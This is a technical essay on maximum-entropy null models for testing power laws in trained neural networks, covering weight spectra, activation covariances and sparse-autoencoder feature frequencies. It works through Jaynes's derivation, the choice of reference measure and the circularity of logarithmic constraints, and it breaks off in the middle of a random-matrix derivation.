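# Maximum-entropy null models for power laws inside trained neural networks

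## Power laws inside trained networks and what a null model is for

Researchers often find heavy tails in trained neural networks. A few values are far larger than the rest, and the distribution is close to a power law. This pattern appears in the eigenvalues of weight matrices, in the variance of activations along different directions, and in how often learned features fire. A maximum-entropy null model helps researchers decide how much of the pattern needs explaining. They start with a few undisputed facts about the data, such as a mean or a covariance, build the least structured probability distribution that satisfies them, and measure how much of the heavy tail it reproduces. Only the rest needs to be explained by what the network learned.

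A null model is a check on a common inference. Someone plots a quantity from a trained network on two logarithmic axes, sees a straight line, and concludes that learning produced it, or that the network sits near a critical point, a boundary between two phases where a physical system fluctuates on every scale. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026), which presents a method for image search, fits straight lines to log-log plots of feature frequencies in seven image collections and treats the close fit (R² between 0.917 and 0.973) as confirmation of "genuine heavy-tailed structure". Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, describe the physicist's version, in which power laws across many networks point to one universal mechanism of the kind found near critical points. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a survey of OpenAI's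 GPT-2 models, found power-law decay in similar plots of the weights, the activations, and the covariance of tokens (the word pieces a language model reads) in a large body of text. It suggested that the network mimics its data. Learning, a nearby critical point and mimicry of the data all predict a straight line, so the line alone is not evidence for one explanation over the others.

### From straight lines to exponents

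A quantity x follows a power law when its probability density falls as a fixed power of x. Few real quantities do so over their whole range, so Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, start the law at a threshold x_min:

p(x) = ((α − 1) / x_min) · (x / x_min)^(−α), for x ≥ x_min and α > 1.

The tail exponent α sets how quickly large values become rare, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Taking logarithms gives ln p(x) = −α ln x + constant, so the plot is a straight line on log-log axes.

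Zipf's law expresses the same pattern in terms of ranks. If N values above the threshold are sorted from largest to smallest, the rank r of a value x is the number of values at least as large as x, which is about N times the probability of exceeding x. Integrating the density gives that probability as (x / x_min)^(−(α − 1)), and solving for x shows that the value at rank r is proportional to r^(−1/(α − 1)). With α = 2 this is 1/r, the form Zipf's law takes for words, where the second most frequent word occurs half as often as the first and the third a third as often. With α = 3 it is r^(−1/2), which falls more slowly. A heavier tail therefore means a smaller α but a steeper rank plot. The two exponents are easy to confuse because many papers on networks write α for the rank exponent, as *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) does for activation eigenvalues. Below, α always stands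 for the density exponent, which equals 1 + 1/(rank exponent).

A straight line on log-log axes is weak evidence even for a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 points each from a power law, a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve) and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight on those axes. Fitting a line can also give the wrong exponent. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman generated a million numbers from a power law with α = 2.5. A least-squares line through the log-log histogram gave 2.26 ± 0.02, while the maximum-likelihood formula, α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min), gave 2.500 ± 0.002. A high R² on a rank plot is even easier to get, because sorting puts the points in descending order whatever distribution they came from.

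### Weights, activations and features

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The layer's spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W and measure how strongly the layer stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If W were large and its entries were independent with equal finite variance, the spectrum would be close to the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has a hard upper edge and so no heavy tail. Conjecture found that the entries of GPT-2's weight matrices look nearly Gaussian, but the singular values decay as a power of their rank before dropping sharply at the end. Hodgkinson and colleagues report that trained weights usually have heavy-tailed eigenvalues and light-tailed entries.

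Activations are the numbers a network computes from an input. *Spectral Lens* (2026) applies the usual measurement to language models. It runs N tokens through the model, records the d activations of one layer for each token, subtracts the averages, and computes the d-by-d covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along one direction. When a power law is fitted to the eigenvalues by rank, the exponent depends on which ranks are included, so *Spectral Lens* fixes a set of rank windows in advance. It uses higher ranks for larger models, whose leading directions hold features the model has already learned.

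Firing frequencies come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a few active features from a large dictionary and reconstructs the vector from them. Researchers use SAEs because their features are easier to interpret than individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. A feature's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with roughly 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 features on an early layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and counted firings over 100,000 new tokens. The rank exponents were between 1.00 and 1.20, so α lies between about 1.83 and 2, close to Zipf's law. The fit was loose (R² between 0.868 and 0.887), and the rarest features fired much less often than a power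 law predicts.

### Likelihood, entropy and KL divergence

Likelihood is a better measure of a model's fit than the straightness of a log-log plot. The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the observed data, and analysts use its natural logarithm, measured in nats. An imaginary SAE with only four features fires 16 times over a short text: feature A eight times, B four times, and C and D twice each. Four models of these firings score as follows.

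| Model | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Log-likelihood of the 16 firings | KL divergence per firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −22.18 | 0.173 |
| Highest entropy with the observed mean rank | 0.472, 0.275, 0.160, 0.093 | −19.58 | 0.011 |
| Zipf's law, 1/rank | 0.48, 0.24, 0.16, 0.12 | −19.49 | 0.005 |
| Observed frequencies | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | −19.41 | 0 |

Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The uniform model has entropy ln 4 = 1.386 nats, the maximum for four outcomes, and the observed frequencies have entropy 1.213 nats. The KL divergence from a true distribution p to a model q, Σ p ln(p/q), is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by using q instead of p. With the observed frequencies as p and the uniform model as q, it is 0.173 nats per firing, or 2.77 nats over 16 firings, which is the difference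 between the top and bottom rows.

A single constraint, the mean rank of 1.875, recovers 2.60 of those 2.77 nats. Zipf's law fits better than this constrained model by only 0.10 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so the sixteen firings give almost no reason to prefer a power law to an exponential decline. The observed frequencies fit best because they are copied from the data, and a fair comparison would score every model on data that wasn't used to fit it. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025) states that when a maximum-entropy distribution matches the averages measured in the data, the mean negative log-likelihood of those data equals the entropy of the model. The constrained model therefore falls short of the observed frequencies by the difference between their entropies, here 1.224 − 1.213 = 0.011 nats per firing.

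### Null models and mechanisms

The constrained model in the table is a null model, a probability distribution that contains only structure the analyst has already accounted for. The analyst chooses the constraints and takes the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies them, following a principle of the physicist E. T. Jaynes. If a more elaborate theory predicts the data no better than the null model, the pattern is not evidence for that theory, though the theory may still be true.

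The random-weights baseline is a cruder comparison that needs no mathematics. It repeats a measurement on a network of the same architecture with untrained or randomised weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and in many settings got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those from trained models. According to one influential theory, the weight spectra of well-trained layers have α between 2 and 6. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, sampled 10,000 random initialisations of a single 512-by-512 layer and found that a small share already fell in that range.

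Newman notes that many different processes generate power laws, so naming one possible process explains little. Here, a mechanism means a specific process in training or in the network's computation that produces the pattern and lets us predict what an intervention would change. If correlations in the training data alone set the exponent, changing the architecture while keeping the dataset should leave the exponent roughly the same, but Hodgkinson and colleagues point out that it does not. The mechanism they propose depends partly on structure that the model imposes.

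An intervention can test either the effects of a pattern or its origin. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small digit classifiers while holding the singular values of every layer fixed, with α at 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20. Accuracy was about the same in all three groups, though lower than under ordinary training. A value of α in the favoured range is therefore not necessary for good performance in this setting, but the experiment does not show what gives ordinary networks their α. In a companion experiment, the same team varied the spectrum at initialisation and found that α after training correlated with α before it. The starting weights are therefore part of the cause, and a null model for weight spectra has to include them.

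### Three questions behind one plot

For weight spectra, it is often impossible to tell from the fit whether the data follow a power law. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared a power law with other curves, layer by layer, in five pretrained image and language models. The power law never fit significantly better than the log-normal, and the results were inconclusive for all 145 layers of GPT-2 Large. Pooling eigenvalues from 100 small networks gave much larger samples, and in these the log-normal fit better in every layer. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) reports clear heavy tails in some weight matrices, but it tests the power law against an exponential. A better fit than the exponential shows only that the tail falls more slowly than an exponential, which is also true of a log-normal tail.

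A power law inside a trained network may already follow from simple constraints. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) studied a layer with random Gaussian weights and a polynomial activation function. They proved that if the covariance of the layer's input has a power-law spectrum, the covariance of its output has one with the same exponent, up to logarithmic factors. The power law in the output therefore doesn't require any learning in that layer. The firing rates of SAE features may likewise follow a power law because the data does. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, gives its features Zipfian firing rates by default on the grounds that concepts in natural data already occur with power-law frequencies.

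Evidence that a specific learned process contributes to a power law must be a difference that the constraints cannot explain. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits power laws to activation spectra before and after training and finds that the rank exponent falls as training proceeds. The power-law shape in the untrained network needs no learned mechanism, but the fall in the exponent might, if a null model that includes the changed scale and correlations of the weights does not reproduce it.

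Whether a tail follows a power law does not determine whether it needs a mechanism to explain it. A perfect power law may follow from the input covariance alone, and a tail that turns out to be log-normal may still require a mechanism.

### How much of the comparison exists

A full comparison would state its constraints, derive the maximum-entropy null model from them, and compare that model's likelihood with a mechanistic model's, all on one trained network. Existing work covers these steps separately, but no study seems to have combined them. There may be an exception in work on surrogate activations or on statistical models of SAE features that fire together.

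Song, Marsili and Jo (2017), in *Resolution and Relevance Trade-offs in Deep Learning*, came nearest to a maximum-entropy null model for trained networks. They trained a deep belief network, an early layered generative model with on-off hidden units, on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and counted how many images produced the same pattern of hidden units. In each layer, the number of patterns shared by exactly k images fell as a power of k. The sixth of ten layers had an exponent close to 2, which corresponds to Zipf's law, and also generated the ten digits in proportions closest to those of the training set. They derived the power law as the distribution that maximises the entropy of the pattern frequencies when the average information per image is fixed. In control tests, ordinary k-means clustering of the same images gave no power law, but some layers with random weights did.

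Song and colleagues did not compare likelihoods, and their derivation is not a null model. The entropy they maximise, which they call relevance, measures how informative a representation is, and they interpret the power law as a sign that training found an efficient one. They also doubt that a maximum-entropy principle suits learning machines. Untrained layers show power laws too, which is a reason not to treat the shape alone as an achievement of training. Song and colleagues concede this when they suggest that the main effect of learning is to arrange the layers in a hierarchy of resolutions.

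Computing the likelihood of a maximum-entropy model is routine for brain recordings. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) describes fitting such a model to the mean activities and pairwise covariances in 90% of a recording and computing its log-likelihood on the other 10%. For artificial networks, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, fitted a random-matrix family with an adjustable tail to the spectra of an image classifier and of Pythia language models. They also compute a marginal likelihood, but it measures how well the network's features account for the training targets, not how probable the observed spectrum is under a null. Mason-Williams and colleagues report likelihood ratios and interventions on the same kind of data, but the curves they compare are standard statistical shapes, not derived from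 known facts about the network, so the ratios cannot show how much of the tail those facts explain.

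## How maximum entropy turns constraints into a distribution, and when that distribution is a power law

Josiah Willard Gibbs maximised entropy under fixed averages to describe physical systems in equilibrium, and in 1957 Jaynes turned the calculation into a general rule for reasoning from incomplete information. The rule needs two inputs, a list of averages and a reference measure. Simple inputs usually produce exponential or bell-shaped curves. A power law appears when the analyst fixes the average logarithm of the quantity, and several authors have offered reasons for fixing that average. Without a good reason, using this null model amounts to fitting a power law to the data.

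### Jaynes's derivation

Suppose a quantity takes values x with unknown probabilities p(x), and the analyst knows the averages of several functions of x. The average of f_k(x) is F_k, so Σ p(x) f_k(x) = F_k for each k, and the probabilities sum to 1. Many distributions usually meet these conditions. To choose among them, the analyst picks a reference measure m(x), a set of positive weights that sets how probability spreads over the values of x when there are no constraints, and maximises the entropy relative to it:

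S = −Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / m(x)]

If every weight is 1, S is the ordinary entropy −Σ p ln p. If the weights sum to 1, S is minus the KL divergence from p to m, so maximising it keeps p as close to m as the constraints allow.

Lagrange multipliers turn this into a problem without constraints. The analyst attaches an unknown number to each condition, λ_0 for the sum of the probabilities and λ_k for the k-th average, and looks for the stationary point of

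S − λ_0 (Σ p(x) − 1) − Σ_k λ_k (Σ p(x) f_k(x) − F_k).

Differentiating with respect to a single probability p(x) and setting the result to zero gives

−ln [p(x) / m(x)] − 1 − λ_0 − Σ_k λ_k f_k(x) = 0,

and solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = m(x) exp(−Σ_k λ_k f_k(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ m(x) exp(−Σ_k λ_k f_k(x)).

Z absorbs λ_0 and makes the probabilities sum to 1. The other multipliers follow from the equations −∂ ln Z / ∂λ_k = F_k. Because S is strictly concave and the constraints are linear in p, any solution is the unique maximum. For a continuous quantity, integrals replace the sums and p(x) is a density.

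For the imaginary sparse autoencoder with four features, the weights were equal and the only constraint was a mean rank of 1.875. The formula becomes p(r) ∝ exp(−λr) for rank r, and λ = 0.54 gives the required mean. Each feature then fires 0.58 times as often as the one ranked above it, which gives the probabilities in the earlier table.

With the functions f_k and the measure m fixed, varying the multipliers gives an exponential family of distributions. Exponential, normal, Poisson and gamma distributions all belong to such families. The log-likelihood of n observations is −n ln Z − Σ_k λ_k Σ_i f_k(x_i), plus a term that doesn't involve the multipliers. The data therefore affect the choice of multipliers only through the sample averages of the f_k, which are called sufficient statistics. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the likelihood peaks where the model's averages equal the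 sample averages. Maximising entropy with the F_k taken from a sample therefore gives the maximum-likelihood member of the family.

### Why maximise entropy?

The oldest argument for maximum entropy is based on counting arrangements. Suppose features A, B, C and D fire 16 times in total, with a mean rank of 1.875. The division 7, 5, 3, 1 can occur in 5,765,760 different orders, and the division 8, 4, 2, 2 from the example in 5,405,400. The division 11, 0, 1, 4 has the same mean rank but can occur in only 21,840 orders. If every sequence of firings is equally likely before the mean rank is known, then the counts given that mean are probably close to the maximum-entropy predictions of 7.5, 4.4, 2.6 and 1.5. For n firings, the number of orders grows roughly as exp(nS), where S is the entropy of the division, so in a long record almost every sequence with the right mean has nearly the maximum-entropy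 frequencies.

John Shore and Rodney Johnson argued in 1980 from consistency instead, asking which function H of the probabilities an analyst can maximise without contradiction. *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data* (Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013) sets out Shore and Johnson's four requirements. They are that (1) the maximum is unique, (2) the answer does not depend on the coordinates that describe x, (3) moving probability from one outcome to another does not change the probabilities of the remaining outcomes, and (4) if the data describe two systems separately, the joint probabilities are products of the separate ones. Requirement (3) makes H a sum of terms f(p), one for each outcome. Requirement (4) then leads to f″(p) + p f‴(p) = 0, whose solution is −p ln p plus terms that do not affect the maximum.

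Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*, admitted that the axioms in their proof do not give the result for discrete outcomes. They added an axiom that new information which agrees with an existing estimate must leave it unchanged. *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) identified a one-parameter class of entropies compatible with the original axioms. Researchers therefore still dispute whether consistency alone singles out Shannon's formula.

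A third justification treats the choice of distribution as a game. In the version in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004), a forecaster announces probabilities q(x), nature draws x from any distribution P that satisfies the constraints, and the forecaster loses −ln q(x). With equal reference weights, the maximum-entropy distribution p* has a logarithm, ln p*(x), that is a constant plus a weighted sum of the f_k(x). Its average under P depends only on the averages F_k, which are the same for every permitted P. A forecaster who announces p* therefore has an expected loss equal to the entropy of p* for every permitted P. Any other announcement has a higher expected loss when nature draws from p* itself, so p* has the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the four-feature example, that loss is 1.224 nats per firing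 for every distribution with a mean rank of 1.875. Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, and they warn that minimax reasoning has problems of its own.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who developed tests for power laws with Clauset and Newman, accepts the mathematics but rejects the principle as a general method of inference. His online notebook *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006, last updated 2025) gives several reasons. The method only produces exponential families, and many distributions found in practice don't belong to one. Nothing in logic or probability theory requires a model's expected values to equal the observed averages. Matching them can produce an absurd model. Some random-graph models of this type concentrate their probability on two very different kinds of graph, and the observed average lies between the two, where the model almost never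 generates a graph. A data analyst also usually has the whole sample and doesn't need to reduce it to a few averages. If the analyst constrains the whole histogram, maximum entropy gives the histogram back. Shalizi concludes that the method works as a shortcut for exact probability calculations in the special circumstances where the counting argument holds.

These objections are strong against anyone who uses maximum entropy to estimate the true distribution. A null model instead tests a hypothesis about which facts matter. The analyst has the full data and deliberately keeps only a few averages from it. The full data can then refute the hypothesis, so a null model that fits badly is still useful. The two-peaked graph models show that a null model can match all its averages and still give the observed data a tiny probability, so the analyst has to check more than the averages. Choosing which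 averages to keep is the hard part for power laws, and this defense of null models doesn't help with that choice.

### Which constraints give a power law

When a continuous quantity x ≥ 1 has equal reference weights and a fixed mean μ, the general formula gives p(x) ∝ exp(−λx). Normalising over x ≥ 1 gives the exponential distribution p(x) = λ exp(−λ(x − 1)). Its mean is 1 + 1/λ, so λ = 1/(μ − 1).

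If the analyst fixes the mean of ln x instead, the formula gives exp(−λ ln x), which is x^(−λ). The multiplier is the tail exponent, so call it α. The integral of x^(−α) from 1 to infinity is 1/(α − 1) as long as α > 1, which gives

p(x) = (α − 1) x^(−α), with ⟨ln x⟩ = −∂ ln Z / ∂α = 1/(α − 1),

where angle brackets stand for an average. Hence α = 1 + 1/⟨ln x⟩. For a power law that starts at x_min, x/x_min takes the place of x, and the result is the same as the maximum-likelihood formula for α in the previous section.

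The two constraints lead to very different tails. A power law with α = 2.5 and an exponential with λ = 0.5, both starting at 1, have the same mean of 3. The chance of a value above 100 is one in a thousand under the power law and about 3 in 10²² under the exponential.

Fixing both averages gives p(x) ∝ x^(−a) exp(−λx), a power law with an exponential cutoff. When a is positive and λ is small, the curve looks like a power law for values well below 1/λ and falls exponentially beyond that. A pure power law with α > 2 has a mean of (α − 1)/(α − 2), and a smaller measured mean makes λ positive. A larger mean would need a negative λ, but the density would then grow without limit at large x, so no maximum-entropy distribution exists. This can happen in real samples when one enormous value pulls up the mean.

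Firing counts are whole numbers, so they need the discrete case, which Visser (2012) worked out in *Zipf's law, power laws, and maximum entropy*. Fixing the mean of ln n for n = 1, 2, 3, … gives p(n) = n^(−α)/ζ(α), where ζ(α) = Σ n^(−α) is the Riemann zeta function. The exponent must satisfy −d ln ζ(α)/dα = ⟨ln n⟩. The continuous formula is inaccurate when most counts are small. For example, the discrete distribution with α = 2 has ⟨ln n⟩ = 0.570, from which the continuous formula would give an exponent of 2.75. Because the sum of 1/n diverges, an exponent of exactly 1 is possible only if n has a maximum value, which is a second parameter.

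### How the reference measure changes the answer

The entropy of a density depends on the scale that the analyst uses for x. Let y = ln x. The density of y is x·p(x), and substituting this into the entropy integral gives

entropy of y = entropy of x − ⟨ln x⟩.

The two entropies differ by ⟨ln x⟩, so different distributions usually maximise them. Equal weights in ln x correspond to m(x) = 1/x in x, because equal steps in ln x cover intervals of x that grow in proportion to x.

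| Averages that the analyst fixes (x ≥ 1) | Equal weights in x: m(x) = 1 | Equal weights in ln x: m(x) = 1/x |
|---|---|---|
| None, but x has a maximum | Flat | 1/x |
| Mean of x | exp(−λx) | exp(−λx)/x |
| Mean of ln x | x^(−α), with α = 1 + 1/⟨ln x⟩ | The same power law |
| Both | x^(−a) exp(−λx) | The same curve |

With equal weights in ln x, maximum entropy gives a power law with exponent 1 before the analyst constrains any average, and fixing the mean only adds a cutoff. Once ⟨ln x⟩ is constrained, the measures uniform in x and uniform in ln x lead to the same distribution, because their entropies differ only by a constant. The measure uniform in ln x contributes a factor of 1/x, so the multiplier falls from α to α − 1 and the exponent of the power law remains α.

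The choice of measure m matters for the spectrum of a weight matrix W, because an analyst can describe the spectrum by the singular values s of W or by the eigenvalues x = s² of WᵀW. Suppose the analyst fixes the mean eigenvalue and treats the eigenvalues as independent draws. A measure uniform in x gives a density proportional to exp(−λx), while a measure uniform in s gives one proportional to x^(−1/2) exp(−λx). Both tails are light, but the second distribution has many more eigenvalues near zero, so the analyst has to justify the measure as well as the constraints. In the extreme case, someone could choose the observed distribution as m, impose no constraints, and get the same distribution back as the "maximum-entropy" answer.

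### Routes to the logarithmic constraint

Pressé and colleagues credit Benoit Mandelbrot with showing, in 1953, that a constraint on the average logarithm produces a power law. Mandelbrot was studying word frequencies, and he justified the constraint by the information content of language. Later authors have reached the same constraint in other ways.

Visser simply assumes that the average logarithm is the only thing an observer knows. He points out that people already measure many quantities on logarithmic scales, including earthquakes, loudness and acidity. Human senses may respond logarithmically because stimuli follow power laws, or the scales may reflect the senses. Visser argues that the method can be used without settling which is the cause.

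Frank (2009), in *The Common Patterns of Nature*, derives the constraint from measurement. If only the ratios between values carry information, raising every value to the same power stretches all logarithmic distances by the same factor and loses nothing. This leads Frank to the measure 1/x and the average of ln x. He explains why such patterns are common by aggregation. When many small processes combine, their separate details tend to cancel, leaving only a few averages. The resulting distribution is exponential if only the arithmetic mean remains, and a power law if only the geometric mean, exp⟨ln x⟩, remains. On this view, a power law only places the underlying process in a large class whose members may have little else in common.

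*Zipf's law unzipped* (Baek, Bernhardsson and Minnhagen, 2011) presents the random group formation model, in which M elements are divided into N groups, such as people into towns or the running words of a novel into distinct words. A group of size k has k places, and with no other knowledge, each element is equally likely to be in any of the M places. Finding the exact place of an element known to be in a group of size k takes a further ln[k N(k)] nats of information, where N(k) is the number of groups of that size. Baek and colleagues choose the distribution of group sizes, P(k) = N(k)/N, that minimises the average of this information while M and N, and therefore the mean group size M/N, stay fixed. The solution is P(k) ∝ exp(−bk)/k.

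This curve matches the table's row for a fixed mean, with equal weights in ln x. Visser showed that the average cost equals ⟨ln k⟩ + ln N − S, where S is the ordinary entropy of P. Minimising the cost is therefore the same as maximising the entropy relative to the measure 1/k, which represents the assumption of equally likely places.

Most real group-size distributions fall more steeply than 1/k. Baek and colleagues attribute the difference to unknown processes that lower the entropy, and they add the lowered entropy as another constraint. The distribution becomes exp(−bk)/k^γ, where γ is the density exponent of its power-law part. They don't know the entropy loss in advance, so they infer it from the size of the largest group, k_max. M, N and k_max then determine the distribution. Thomas Hardy's novels contain 1,342,258 words, 30,744 of them distinct, and "the" occurs 74,165 times, from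 which the model gives γ = 1.66. Over six datasets, γ ranged from 1.08 for Korean family names to 1.98 for the populations of French communes, and the predicted curves followed the data closely in the plots.

Baek and colleagues then deleted 99% of Hardy's words at random. The three new totals gave γ = 1.97, and the prediction again matched the data well, although the entropy of the reduced text was 1.49 nats rather than the predicted 1.65. The exponent therefore depends on how much text the analyst counts. Anyone comparing exponents between samples of different sizes, such as feature firings over different numbers of tokens, needs to allow for this.

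A fourth route uses costs. Peterson and Dill (2011), in *Power-law distribution functions derived from maximum entropy and a symmetry relationship*, imagined particles joining a community whose members share the cost of each new arrival. Peterson, Dixit and Dill (2015), in *A maximum entropy framework for non-exponential distributions*, generalised the idea. A newcomer to a community of size k faces an intrinsic cost μ°, and each existing member gives a discount equal to a fraction 1/k_0 of what the newcomer ends up paying. The price μ_k then satisfies

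μ_k = μ° − k μ_k / k_0, so μ_k = μ° k_0 / (k + k_0).

The total cost, summed over successive members, grows approximately as μ° k_0 ln(k + k_0 − ½). Fixing its average therefore fixes the average of a logarithm, so the distribution has a power-law tail with exponent μ° k_0, with the Lagrange multiplier absorbed into the units of cost. If k_0 is very large, members give almost no discount, the total cost is proportional to size, and the distribution is exponential. Peterson and colleagues fitted the model to 13 datasets, including protein interactions, deaths in terrorist attacks and the words of *Moby-Dick*, and it passed a goodness-of-fit test on all of them.

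### Changing the entropy instead

Some physicists keep the ordinary mean as the constraint but replace Shannon's entropy with a different one. The best-known alternative is Constantino Tsallis's entropy, (1 − Σ p^q)/(q − 1), which becomes Shannon's as q approaches 1. When q is below 1, fixing the mean gives a distribution proportional to (w + cx)^(−1/(1−q)), where w and c are constants. Its tail is a power law with exponent α = 1/(1−q), so α = 3 when q = 2/3.

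Pressé and colleagues object that this entropy violates the product requirement of Shore and Johnson. They found that it replaces the product of two separate probabilities u and v with a joint probability p that satisfies p^(q−1) = u^(q−1) + v^(q−1) − 1. With q = 2/3 and two events of probability 0.1 each, the joint weight before normalisation is about 0.028, almost three times the product of 0.01, even though nothing in the data suggests that the events are related. They conclude that a heavy tail should come from the constraints or the reference measure, never from the entropy.

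Tsallis answered that the Shore–Johnson axioms do not apply to strongly correlated systems, and the exchange continued in *Reply to C. Tsallis' "conceptual inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson axioms"*. Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2025), in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, proposed an additional axiom for identifying generalised entropies consistently. The objection is serious for null models whatever the outcome for physics, because an entropy that introduces correlations by itself adds structure the analyst never declared. Another problem is practical. Researchers often choose q by fitting it to the data, and Pressé and colleagues ask why anyone who already has the full distribution would then need a variational principle.

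### The circularity objection

The same question applies to the logarithmic constraint. The log-likelihood of n observations under a power law above 1 is

n ln(α − 1) − α Σ ln x_i.

The power-law likelihood depends on the data only through Σ ln x_i, so the mean of ln x is the sufficient statistic. A maximum-entropy null model that takes ⟨ln x⟩ from the same sample therefore has the maximum-likelihood α. The null model and the fitted power law are then the same distribution, so their log-likelihood ratio is zero.

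The ratio is zero on any data, including data that look nothing like a power law. If every observation equalled 2.718, ln x would always be 1, both procedures would return a power law with α = 2, and the ratio would still be zero. It is also zero on new data, because both procedures keep the α they got from the old data. In the four-feature example, fixing the mean logarithm of the rank at its observed value of 0.484 gives probabilities proportional to rank^(−1.09), exactly the curve that a maximum-likelihood fit of a power law in rank would find. The earlier null fixed the mean rank and was an exponential, so comparing it with Zipf's law did provide some information.

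Maximum entropy can produce any density g, not only a power law, if the analyst constrains the average of ln g, as Shalizi notes. However, this constraint will generally not produce the right family of distributions around g. Visser similarly admits that his most general model, "because it can fit almost anything, [...] can 'explain' almost anything".

The constraint explains the distribution only if the analyst can justify the constraint's form, its numerical value, or both without using that distribution. If theory or a separate measurement supplies a value c for the mean logarithm, the predicted exponent is 1 + 1/c, which the data could contradict. For example, a theorem by Paquette, Xiao and Zhu about layers with random weights lets an analyst use the measured exponent of the input spectrum to predict the mean logarithm in the tail of the output spectrum, without measuring the output.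 A match would show that the tail exponent of the output spectrum needs no further explanation.

By this standard, Visser's derivation explains nothing about any particular dataset, because it takes the value of ⟨ln n⟩ from observation and assumes the form of the constraint. He claims little more than that constraining ⟨ln n⟩ is the simplest way to get a power law from maximum entropy.

Frank's argument is better at predicting the distribution's form. If an analyst can establish beforehand that only ratios matter, it predicts a power law, which a log-normal tail would contradict, though the exponent must still be fitted. The premise is also doubtful for weight matrices. Weight decay, a common training method, penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. That would be a reason to fix the mean eigenvalue, and fixing the mean does not produce a heavy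 tail.

Random group formation has two versions. The version with equally likely places uses only M and N and fixes the exponent at 1. It is a proper null model, but the exponents of up to 1.98 in Baek and colleagues' data show that it often fails. The full version also takes k_max, the size of the largest group, from the dataset it is meant to predict. Because k_max is not the sufficient statistic, the prediction could have been wrong, so its success with three inputs is informative. But the predicted distribution is a power law with an exponential cutoff, so a maximum-likelihood fit of that family will always do at least as well. k_max also stands in for unknown processes without identifying them. *Quantifying Knowledge Production Efficiency with Thermodynamics*, which studies scientific concepts, describes the curve that follows from the mean size and the mean logarithmic size as a "principled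 baseline". If both averages come from the data being compared with it, that baseline is a fitted power law with a cutoff.

The cost-sharing derivation would pass if someone measured the costs. Peterson and Dill say they have no way to derive μ° for a particular problem, and Peterson and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that they have no microscopic model for k_0. They instead estimated both numbers from the full distributions. The 13 good fits show that the curve is flexible enough to describe many kinds of data, but they are not evidence that anyone shares costs.

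Metzig and Colijn (2020), in *A Maximum Entropy Method for the Prediction of Size Distributions*, come closest to using a constraint that is justified independently of the size distribution. They study a system of constant size in which elements and groups leave and new elements tend to join larger groups. From the mean group size and the turnover rate, they derive the power-law exponent and the exponential cutoff, and simulations and exact calculations confirm the result. The turnover rate is a property of the process, so it doesn't have to be inferred from the size distribution. But it comes from a particular mechanism, so a null model that uses it already includes that mechanism and cannot test whether the mechanism is needed.

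## Building the null for weights, activations and features

To test a pattern in a trained network against a maximum-entropy null, an analyst draws many artificial datasets from the null and computes the same statistic on each. The p-value is the share of these datasets in which the statistic is at least as extreme as in the real data. *Maximum entropy models as a tool for building precise neural controls* (Savin and Tkačik, 2017) recommends this procedure for brain recordings. It can show, for example, whether all the neurons in a group are silent together more often than their separate firing rates imply.

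An analyst cannot use a null to test a quantity that the null holds fixed, because every artificial dataset has it too. The analyst may therefore be able to test a power law with one null but not with another that has it built in.

### Fixing the variance of the weights

The least an analyst can fix about a weight matrix is the typical size of its entries. Let W have N rows and M columns, and fix the expected sum of its squared entries at NMσ². With equal reference weights for all matrices, the general maximum-entropy formula gives

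p(W) ∝ exp(−Σ w_ij² / 2σ²).

This distribution is a product with one factor per entry, so the entries are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². The analyst did not have to assume either property. The physicist Roger Balian derived the standard Gaussian random matrices this way, and *Information functionals and the notion of (un)certainty* (2007) sets out the steps. The sum of squares is the trace of WᵀW, which is the same in every basis. *Nonextensive and superstatistical generalizations of random-matrix theory* (2009) points out that the distribution therefore has no preferred directions. Sampling from it only takes a Gaussian random-number generator.

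The spectrum takes more work. Let x_1, …, x_M be the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, where dividing by N keeps them on the same scale as the matrix grows, and let γ = M/N be at most 1. Changing variables from entries to eigenvalues gives

ln p(x_1, …, x_M) = Σ_i [ ½(N − M − 1) ln x_i − N x_i / 2σ² ] + Σ_{i<j} ln |x_i − x_j| + constant.

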